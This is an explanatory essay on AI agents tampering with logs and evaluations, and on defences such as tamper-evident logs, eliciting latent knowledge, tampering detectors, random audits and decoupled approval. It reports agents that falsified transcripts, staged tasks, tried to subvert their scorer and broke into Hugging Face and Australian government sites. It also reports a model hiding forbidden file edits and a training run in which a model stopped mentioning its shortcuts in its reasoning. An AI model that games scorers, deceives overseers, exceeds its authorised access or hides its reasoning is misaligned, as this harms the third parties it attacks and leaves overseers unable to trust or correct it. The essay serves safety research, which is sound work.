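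## Altered logs and falsified records

Most of the evidence about tampering comes from records of what models did, and a model that can edit a grader can often edit a log too. A record is good evidence of an event when three conditions hold:

- The event produced the entry, so the entry would have been different if the event had not happened.
- The party under judgement could not write the entry freely.
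- That party gains nothing by changing it.

Suppose an online shop reviews 1,000 refunds, and its agent checked the customer's identity in 800 of them. A separate service logs every completed check and mistakenly logs 2 that never took place. If a refund has an entry, the chance that the agent ran the check is 800/802, or 99.8%. Now suppose the agent writes the log itself. If it also logs false checks for half of the 200 refunds where it skipped them, the chance falls to 800/900, or 89%. If it does so for all 200, the chance falls to 80%, the same as the evaluator's estimate without the log.

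The second and third conditions can substitute for each other. A cleaner who writes down the finished rooms to remember where to start tomorrow could write anything but has no reason to lie. If the employer starts using those notes to pay by the room, the same entries become weaker evidence, even if this cleaner is honest. A log from door sensors that the cleaner can't tamper with would still be good evidence, however much the cleaner wanted to change it.

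### Deletion, falsification, staging and omission

The owner of the robot that threw out a phone along with the sweet wrappers could end up with a misleading record in several ways.

| | What the robot does | Entries that remain | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | erases "14:10, phone picked up" | true | a gap, or a copy kept elsewhere |
| Falsification | changes the entry to "14:10, wrapper picked up" | false | the phone in the bin |
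| Staging | leaves the phone on the desk until the camera has saved a picture, then throws it out | true | evidence of what happened later |
| Omission | nothing, because the log has no field for objects picked up | true | a source outside the log |

Staging is easy to overlook because nobody alters the record. The phone really was on the desk, but the robot put it there for the camera. Deletion and omission can look identical afterwards, since a missing entry may have been erased or never written. The difference matters for judging the robot, but in both cases the owner has to find the phone some other way.

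### Why scoring a record gives a reason to change it

An evaluator who starts scoring a record weakens the third condition. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The score depends on the record, or the agent believes that it does.
2. Some other version of the record would score higher than the true one.
3. The agent can produce that version, or thinks it might be able to.
4. Producing it costs less than earning the same score honestly, after allowing for the risk of discovery.

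An agent in this position has a reason to alter the record. Whether it does so depends on whether it cares about the score, which is as open to dispute here as for reward tampering in general.

An agent becomes more likely to alter its records as the evaluator becomes stricter. If an evaluator checks only the final database, a customer-service agent that skipped the identity check gains nothing by changing its transcript. Auditors caught such violations by reading transcripts that the benchmark did not score. If the benchmark did score them, an agent would have a reason to alter them.

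The fourth step can be put in numbers. Let a pass be worth 1 and a fail 0. The agent passes honestly with probability p. If it alters the record, the evaluator discovers this with probability d and deducts L, and otherwise the agent passes. Altering pays when

(1 − d) − d · L > p.

With p = 0.9, d = 0.3 and no deduction beyond the fail, altering the record is worth 0.7 and honest work 0.9, so the agent has no reason to cheat. If the task is impossible, p is 0, and altering the record is worth more than honest work unless discovery is certain. A deduction equal to the value of a pass (L = 1) would then deter the agent only if the chance of discovery were at least half.

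### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. An agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to share an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

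Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, give the fullest account of the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Within hours of finding the board, the agents could work out the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check that they had used the specified weakness. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had set up no such check, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag it already had.

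The agents therefore spent days trying to deceive a reader who did not exist. They pursued three main approaches:

- replacing the target software with an easier version, so that a break-in through the specified weakness would really happen (staging);
- altering transcripts and logs (falsification and deletion);
- interfering with the grading itself.

The investigators believe that these projects made up most of the board's activity between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack. The projects led to the attack because the agents hoped to find details of the scorer in data stored at Hugging Face. An AI classifier read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and tagged 97 as wanting the scorer's code or information about it.

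At least 20% of the agents examined expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and earlier counts with looser criteria gave about 50%. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contain falsified entries, in which the recorded command or result is not the real one. All the cases the investigators found were small tests. In one, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" appears to have returned a different word. They found no agent that had used a falsified entry to pass its task or managed to change an entry already in its transcript.

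The impossible tasks seem to have mattered a lot, as we would expect from the inequality. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI found in its own report that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%.

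One part of the agents' behaviour fits the argument less well. Some of them ran experiments likely to ruin their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer. An agent that cared only about its own score would not usually do that, though some of these agents had concluded that they could no longer pass anyway. Many wrote that they wanted to help their peers. The scorer still explains what they were all working on, but it doesn't fully explain why each took part.

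The incident also does not show how often agents alter records in ordinary work. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running without some of its usual safeguards. Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days.

In every case the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about altering transcripts concerned the automated scorer. Attempts to deceive people were rare and mostly weak. One agent, for example, wrote a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. But a search of all the transcripts found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human to what was happening, and none did.

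### How far the investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, including one it had asked them to add. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and they acknowledge that wanting companies to invite outsiders again affected some of their judgement calls.

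The investigators couldn't run the research model themselves. They also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. Sol made errors that they missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. They did not notice it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

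The figure of 7% is probably too low. The search missed several falsified entries that the investigators knew about from other sources, and most transcripts were missing some of the agent's activity. More skilful falsifications would also have been harder to find. The investigators argue that if agents had gone much further, they should have found some intermediate cases, which is reasonable but not conclusive.

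Agents could also have altered the record of the message board, because they had gained administrator access to the system that stored it by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators found only failed attempts and little motive, so they think it unlikely that agents changed much, but they can't rule it out.

### Concealment in other settings

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes cases involving a single model rather than a collective. Earlier, unreleased versions of the model sometimes did something they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. In one case, the model edited files without permission and made sure the edits would not appear in the project's change history. In another, it got the answer to a numerical question by a forbidden method, then took care not to state a suspiciously narrow margin of error.

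Anthropic put the rate below 0.001% of interactions. This can include only concealment that somebody detected, so it is less reassuring than a similar rate for a fault that doesn't involve concealment. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during these episodes and found patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion, which are better evidence of intent than a missing log entry would be.

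Investigators had no such evidence in Australia. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but did not reach individual medical records. The government learned of the breach almost three months later, as Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. The security company Asymmetric Security then spent 48 hours examining public traces that OpenAI agents left on this and other targets from March to September.

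The company's report, *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), found that the agents had apparently started with research tasks such as collecting health statistics. They entered test versions of several public websites and, as far as the investigators know, obtained only data that was already public. But some records were erased or inaccessible, so public information alone could not rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data.

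The agents opened private accounts on a web service, which hid their searches, and created temporary mailboxes, one of which deleted itself after 48 hours. Asymmetric could not determine whether the agents were deliberately covering their tracks, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026), although the headline suggests they were. Either explanation is plausible, since an agent would choose a mailbox that deletes itself whether it wanted to hide or just needed an address to register with.

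Some of the traces survived because outsiders had kept copies. A web archive preserved a number of the agents' requests. Another page, where an agent had asked for help with the health statistics, survived as a copy after a human administrator of the original site deleted it. So even in this case, agents did not cause every gap in the record.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Much of the evidence from the Hugging Face incident comes from the agents' written reasoning, the text a model produces while working out what to do. In it, the agents openly discussed falsifying their transcripts. The investigators searched for agents planning to manipulate this reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. They aren't sure why, but one possibility they raise is that the models may have learned not to worry about a scorer reading it, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it.

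Written reasoning fails the second condition completely, because the model being judged writes all of it. Its value as evidence therefore depends on the third condition, that the model gains nothing by leaving things out. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google that accidentally broke this condition, because a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

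The run was small and not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms for shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest a shortcut | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

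If the rise in suspicious features reflects the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Those it acknowledged fell only from 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the run by its reasoning would still have concluded that the penalty was working, because the model was using far fewer of the telltale words.

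In a comparable run where the process that applied the penalty could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. However, the evidence is one small run that Google analysed afterwards, not a planned experiment with many repetitions. It also doesn't show that the model meant to hide anything, because training that penalises a sentence makes it rarer whether or not the model understands why.

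Google responds by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. This keeps the record more informative, but developers who see a model planning to cheat can't simply train the plan away. They have to detect the cheating in the model's actions or fix the task that encouraged it. The tradeoff seems worthwhile, because a model that still takes shortcuts but has stopped mentioning them is harder to correct than one that mentions them.

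### Records that somebody else keeps

The general remedy for altered records is to have a separate party receive each entry as it arises, store it where the agent cannot reach it, and protect it against later change. A common method gives every entry a short code, computed from its own text and the code of the entry before it. If someone rewrites Monday's 14:10 entry on Friday, its code no longer matches its text, and recomputing that code changes every later code as well. Anyone who wrote down Monday's final code can detect the change without keeping a copy of the log.

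The Hugging Face incident gives some evidence that separation helps. Agents often edited or deleted the logs they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, which a different mechanism had recorded. The agents usually realised this. One called the log it could reach "Not source of truth", and others made the edits anyway in case they helped. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had tried and failed to erase or modify their activity logs during internal tests.

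The 96 transcripts with falsified entries were also kept separately, but the agents had changed what the recording system received, so it stored the false version. Protecting a log from changes doesn't help if an entry is already false when it arrives. The remedy is to record the event at a point the agent doesn't control, such as the machine that carries out a command, and compare the two accounts. In the July incident, the agents' preparations for falsifying entries still appeared in their transcripts, where investigators could find them.

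The same limit applied to the agents' own message board. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, they began signing important messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 agents posted keys, and the investigators counted 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed that a message came from the holder of a particular key, but the message could still be wrong. One agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

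Even perfect protection against tampering would not prevent staged events or omissions. A tamper-proof archive would preserve the picture of the phone on the desk but still have no field for what the robot threw away.

Whoever keeps a log may also have an interest in what it shows. OpenAI kept its agents' transcripts, and outsiders could study them because OpenAI agreed to hand them over. In the Australian case, Asymmetric had only public traces, and OpenAI was best placed to fill the gaps. A log held by the developer protects the developer against its agents, but a government that wants to judge the developer needs a copy that the developer cannot edit or withhold.

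Someone also has to read the record in time. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. Forlini reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation, and that the company found evidence of its agents' role only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

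## Scoring the world rather than its appearance

Even a log that nobody can alter contains only what somebody chose to record. A more ambitious remedy is to score the state of the world itself, whatever the log or the camera shows. One objection is that if two states will always look the same to everyone, nobody has a reason to prefer one of them.

### Does an unseen difference matter?

Robert Nozick answered with a thought experiment, the *experience machine*. The machine can give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. You won't remember plugging in, so nothing will feel fake. Everyone else can use a machine too, so nobody needs you outside. If you would still refuse to plug in, you seem to care about something besides how your life feels.

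On the opposing view, only experiences have value in themselves. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, a defender of this view can agree that winning a Nobel Prize improves your life, but only through the pleasure or other mental states it causes.

Most people say they would refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2014) reports that 84% refused after reading Nozick's 1974 version, and *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven 2018) reports that 71% refused after reading a shorter text. Philosophers long treated such reactions as a decisive argument. But about a third of those who refused in Weijers's study had rejected the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down.

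People may also prefer the life they already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in a machine and to say whether they would want to leave. Only about half wanted to leave when they were told nothing about their real life. Weijers then wrote a version about a stranger who had spent years moving between the machine and reality, and support for reality was 40 percentage points lower than with Nozick's text.

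The refusals are therefore weak evidence that contact with reality is valuable in itself, but the case for scoring unseen states doesn't depend on them. Someone who thinks that only experiences matter still has to count everyone's experiences, and an evaluator has access to very few of them. For example, the airline's log didn't record the bad afternoon of the woman who found at the airport that her brother had cancelled her ticket. A camera can't record pain or pleasure directly, so on this view nearly everything of value is hidden from it.

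The objection also confuses two kinds of difference. Some differences may leave no trace that anyone could ever find. Far more often, one evaluator misses something that someone else could observe. Anyone could find the discarded phone by opening the rubbish bag, researchers measured Volkswagen's real emissions by putting equipment in the cars, and anyone walking past Nozick's machine could see the person in it. A sceptic who sets aside the first kind of difference must still deal with every failure described so far, because they all involve the second.

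### Utility computed from a learned model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent should compute its utility from a model of the world rather than directly from its observations. His dogs, for example, are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs in his model of the house, so a film of happy dogs would not satisfy him.

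The proposal has two steps. First, the agent uses its history h, which contains all its past actions and observations, to find the most probable model of its environment:

q₀ = the model q that maximises P(h | q) · ρ(q).

P(h | q) is the probability that model q would produce that history, and ρ(q) is the prior probability of q, which is higher for simpler models. Second, the agent considers every sequence z of hidden states that the model allows and averages their utilities:

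u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) · u(h, z), summed over all z.

The cleaning robot gets 10 points for a clean floor, and loses 3 for cleaning and 1 for covering the camera. In its model, the floor might have a 95% chance of being clean if the robot cleans it, and a 2% chance if it doesn't, because somebody else may have cleaned it. Cleaning is then worth 9.5 − 3 = 6.5 points, covering the camera 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and doing nothing 0.2, so the robot cleans. Covering the camera wouldn't raise the estimated chance of a clean floor, because the robot's history would show that it had covered the lens, and its model would therefore treat the black picture as no evidence about the floor.

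For the same reason, such an agent has no incentive to use the delusion box. It knows which program it gave the box, so under its model the pleasant observations come from that program. Judging the future by the present reward function did not provide this protection. Hibbard shows the result in two small examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents.

The approach assumes that the agent's model of the world is accurate. Hibbard (2013) accepts this in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, but points out that a bad model causes simpler disasters anyway. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a fair reply about errors that spoil the agent's own plans, but it is less reassuring about errors that harm only other people, such as a robot being wrongly certain that a bag holds only sweet wrappers.

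Even with an accurate model, the designer still has to say which part of it matters. In chess, the designer can write the model in advance and define utility on it, but in the physical world the agent learns the model later. Hibbard therefore suggests giving the agent specifications to match against the model it learns. A person might be specified by a name, an address and some photographs. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

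A specification can also match the wrong variable in a robot's model. Suppose a designer supplies 1,000 photographs of clean floors, and the model contains one variable for whether the floor is clean and another for whether the scene in front of the camera looks clean. Both variables fit all 1,000 photographs. If the robot picks the second as its goal, it has a good reason to hang a picture of a clean floor in front of its camera, even if its model of the world is excellent.

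John Wentworth named this difficulty in the 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem*. People's values concern *latent variables*, the things they believe exist but do not observe directly. Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds to rank. If a genocide is under way in one of these worlds but the pictures don't show it, the person will rank that world about as high as an otherwise similar one without it, even though they would object if they knew.

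A variable someone cares about may have no counterpart in the AI's model. For example, a manager might want "good morale", while the AI models each employee's conversations, sleep and pay, with no single quantity for morale. The manager may never have decided whether most combinations of these count as good morale. Hibbard's proposal therefore explains what a utility function should be about, but leaves open how to find those things in a model that nobody wrote by hand.

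### Asking the model what it knows

One could train a model to answer questions instead of searching it for the right variable. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) called the problem of getting a model to report what it knows *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the standard example of a diamond in a guarded vault. It describes an AI that is excellent at predicting what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. The owner could choose a security plan for which the AI predicts a video of a safe diamond. But a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and leave a fake would produce the same video. To predict that video, the AI may well have to represent the theft internally, so the owner would like to ask it whether the diamond is really there.

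Suppose the owner trains the AI to answer such questions, using cases where people know the answer. It could learn to be a *direct translator*, which reports what the AI itself represents, or a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would conclude from the video. On 1,000 training questions that people answered correctly, both get every answer right. But if a thief has left a convincing fake, the translator answers "stolen" and the simulator answers "safe".

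Mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse by favouring the simulator. If people marked five stolen diamonds as safe because the fakes fooled them, the simulator would match all 1,000 answers and the translator only 995.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this argument into theorems. They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if the AI considers it the most probable. They call an agent *robustly capable* if it earns the most reward possible in every situation it might face. Under suitable conditions, a capable enough agent with enough information is truthful whenever it is honest, so rewarding correct answers looks like a sensible way to train honesty.

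Their next two results show how it can fail:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training *may* still produce a simulator, provided that it has no preference among agents that do equally well in training.

The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee only for methods that judge an agent by its behaviour alone. In practice, training finds some equally successful solutions more easily than others. Nobody knows whether it would more easily find a translator, which converts the AI's concepts into human ones, or a simulator, which predicts how people think. Either could be simpler to learn. Developers could also use evidence from inside the model, which the theorem doesn't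 cover.

Better cameras would not always remove the problem either. In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, a drone sends its operator every reading from its laser scanner. The operator has the same data as the drone but can't interpret the cloud of points, so they can't tell the shape of the object in front of the drone. Lang and Forré propose modelling the evaluator's beliefs to handle such cases, but this requires knowing those beliefs. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers share one set of variables, so they don't address the pointers problem.

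Some evidence suggests that models contain knowledge worth eliciting. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that simple patterns in their internal activity track whether a statement is true. The paper applies this in a new method, in which developers train the model to answer under oversight ranging from poor to good, then tell it in use that the evaluator is ideal.

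No training example can show what an ideal evaluator would approve. The hope is that a model that has learned how answers change as oversight improves will continue the trend, but a model that simulates the best real evaluator fits the training data equally well. So Friedl and colleagues' argument still seems to apply, though they offered no solution to ELK themselves in June 2026.

### Detecting tampered measurements

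Detecting measurement tampering may be easier than eliciting everything a model knows. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four sets of examples to test this. Each example has several measurements, such as three checks for a diamond. When every measurement looks good, the example is a *real positive* if the outcome is good and a *fake positive* if the outcome is bad.

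| Dataset | What the measurements should show | What can fool them | How the best detectors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | whether a "diamond" is still in a Python list | code that leaves a hard rock or changes what the list prints | far better than simple methods |
| Generated stories | whether an AI in a story earns its target profit | a forged bank website | far better than simple methods |
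| Text properties | whether a text meets a certain condition | edits made for other reasons | better, but well short of training on true answers |
| Function correctness | whether a program is right | a wrong program that passes the given tests | no better than simple methods |

The researchers had a *trusted* set of easy examples, where the measurements were always right, and an *untrusted* set, where they were sometimes wrong. They first trained a language model to predict the measurements. Their most successful tampering detector was a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. They trained it to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagreed, for instance because the list still printed "diamond" but the hardness check failed. Such disagreement suggests a botched attempt at tampering. They then applied the probe to cases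 where all the measurements agreed, hoping that successful tampering looks similar inside the model.

The score was the probability that the detector rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This probe scored 0.95 on the diamonds and 0.86 on the stories. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) reran it in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* and got 0.985 and 0.961. They suspect small differences in training explain the gap and warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly.

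These scores are good, but the material was easy because Roger and colleagues wrote or generated the tampering themselves, and nothing in their experiments was trying to evade the detector. Rewarding an agent for a low tampering score would give it a reason to evade the detector too. The method also needs examples of failed tampering to learn from, and in the two datasets where it did worst, failed tampering leaves no strong evidence.

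Daniels and colleagues' own method, ACE, avoids that last requirement. It trains two classifiers that must agree on the trusted examples but confidently disagree on some of the untrusted ones. One might learn "the measurements look good" and the other "the diamond is there". In the tampering experiments, the researchers used the classifier that gives the pessimistic answer when the two disagree. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the diamonds and beat the simple methods on the stories, without using any untrusted measurements. It could therefore help with an agent too skilful to leave failed attempts, but it needs a reasonable estimate of how often appearance and reality differ.

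A more general approach, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, looks for any case where a model reaches its output in an unusual way. In 2024 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models that answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and use a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. Their detector scored 0.95 at telling the two cases apart. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose suspected that such detectors were partly recognising the names. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), they used 16 names of each kind, tested on names that were not in the detectors' training data, and found that detection became harder on most tasks.

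With access to unlabelled test examples, Johnston and colleagues' best detector averaged 0.94 on the model Mistral 7B and 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked on every task, and on Llama's non-arithmetic tasks many did little better than chance. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* adds that the group's new methods, which traced how internal activity affected the output, did not consistently beat methods that only looked at the activity. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake but need to improve before anyone relies on them for higher-stakes uses.

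A detector's flags can also be mostly wrong when fakes are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 runs with good measurements are fake. A detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real successes would flag 90 fakes and 9,990 real successes. Fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct. A flag would still help someone decide where to look, but it would be a poor reason to punish an agent.

A camera may show a safe diamond because the diamond is safe or because a thief has staged the picture. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses an analogy from number theory to explore whether an efficient program could always tell two such mechanisms apart, and so whether tampering can always be recognised in principle.

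The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a smaller number a, computing aⁿ and dividing by n. If the remainder is a, the number passes. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every choice of a, because subtracting 1 from each of its factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. Someone who knew only the Fermat test could search for primes with some rare extra property and keep finding non-primes like 561.

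ARC knew of no two mechanisms that nobody can tell apart, and 561 isn't an example, because better tests catch it. But people had the Fermat test long before they had the better ones, and a learning algorithm could also have only the weaker test. The essay's author guessed a perhaps 20% chance of a general theorem strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. If there is no efficient way to detect some kind of tampering, rewarding honesty can't help, because the AI can't tell whether the diamond is safe either.

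### More sensors and surprise inspections

A simpler response is to add cameras. The cleaning robot scores 7 for cleaning and 9 for covering its one camera. If it loses another point for each extra camera it covers, covering them all scores 8 with two cameras, 7 with three and 6 with four, so with four the robot cleans. This assumes that the robot has to disable each camera separately. If all four send their pictures through the same cable, and the evaluating program counts a dead feed as "no mess", the robot can unplug the cable, lose only 1 point and score 9 again.

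ARC sees some promise in making tampering harder than the task itself, partly because other AI systems could help design the sensors and search their records for anything odd. But it worries about relying on this, because sensor readings are data on a computer, and a system that controlled the computer could rewrite them all. It also seems unstable to depend on the defenders' greater power to stop capable systems that would tamper if they could. In a LessWrong discussion titled *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a critic argued that robust and redundant measurements can't be built for most important tasks people want AI to do. That seems right for a goal such as good long-term policy advice, but less so for guarding a vault.

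Occasional full inspections can cover what the sensors miss. Suppose a person visits the office on a random share q of afternoons and looks at the floor. If she finds that the robot has covered the camera, it loses the 10 points for a clean floor and a further L points. Covering the camera then has an average score of 9 − q · (10 + L), so cleaning scores higher whenever

q > 2 / (10 + L).

With no extra deduction, the owner must inspect more than 20% of afternoons to make the robot clean. If she inspects 25 afternoons out of 100, and each inspection subtracts 5 points from the true value, the robot cleans every day and the true value is 700 − (25 × 5) = 575. Without inspections, the robot covers the camera every day and the true value is −100.

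The result depends on the inspection being sound. If she notices the problem only with probability s, the required share is 2 / (s · (10 + L)):

| Extra deduction, L | She always notices | Half the time | One time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | impossible |
| 30 | 5% | 10% | 50% |

False alarms limit how far larger deductions can make up for poor inspections. If she also wrongly accuses an honest robot in 5% of inspections, the robot loses the same 10 + L points each time. In the bottom right case, s must then be reduced from 10% to 5%, and no frequency of inspection is enough.

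If inspected runs count in training, covering the camera gets less reward on average, so training makes it rarer even if the robot doesn't understand that it might be caught. The audits in Moya and colleagues' digit task worked roughly this way. Random inspection also lets the owner estimate how many bad runs she is missing. If she inspects 100 randomly chosen runs and finds nothing wrong, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all runs are bad.

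The robot must not be able to predict the visits, or it can clean on those days and cover the camera on the others. Volkswagen's cars did something similar by fully controlling their emissions only when they detected a test. The visits must also happen before the evidence has gone. Inspecting 25% of the time may be enough to remove the incentive to cheat, but it would still miss three quarters of any cheating that occurred. Nobody would accept that for an action that could cause a serious accident, so such actions have to be checked before the robot takes them.

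### Approval for actions the agent has not taken

An evaluator can also avoid scoring outcomes by judging actions before the agent takes them, but the agent may be able to interfere with the approval. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind addressed this in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). At each step, their method draws two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one, and the supervisor gives feedback on the other.

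Suppose a robot chooses between cleaning and tampering with equal probability. The supervisor would give cleaning 7 points and tampering −1. Tampering alters the feedback channel so that it adds 10 points to any score the supervisor gives.

| Action being judged | Average feedback if the robot has just carried it out | Average feedback if it is drawn separately |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 7 | 7 + 5 = 12 |
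| Tampering | −1 + 10 = 9 | −1 + 5 = 4 |

In the ordinary arrangement, tampering improves the feedback it receives, so training makes it more common. In the decoupled arrangement, the robot has tampered half the time whichever action the supervisor is judging, so both actions gain an average of 5 points. Cleaning stays 8 points ahead of tampering, as the supervisor intended. Uesato and colleagues proved that the method gives the right incentives for a certain class of corruption, and it also worked in simulated 3D worlds where tampering was possible.

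More selective tampering defeats this approach. If the altered channel reported −10 for cleaning and 10 for tampering, regardless of what the supervisor said, the averages would be −1.5 for cleaning and 4.5 for tampering, and training would favour tampering. An agent would have to find such a change by chance or design it, which is less likely for a simple robot than for a model that can read and edit the code that delivers its feedback.

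Decoupling protects the supervisor's judgement on its way to the agent but doesn't improve it. She has to assess an action without seeing its result. If the robot proposes to "adjust the camera" and she doesn't realise that this means covering the lens, she may approve it, and her mistaken approval will reach the agent unaltered. MONA, the 2025 method that kept agents from blocking a camera, also requires its overseer to foresee which moves will turn out well. A designer can work that out in advance for a small grid, but for a long change to a large program she may need the agent's own explanation of what the change will do.
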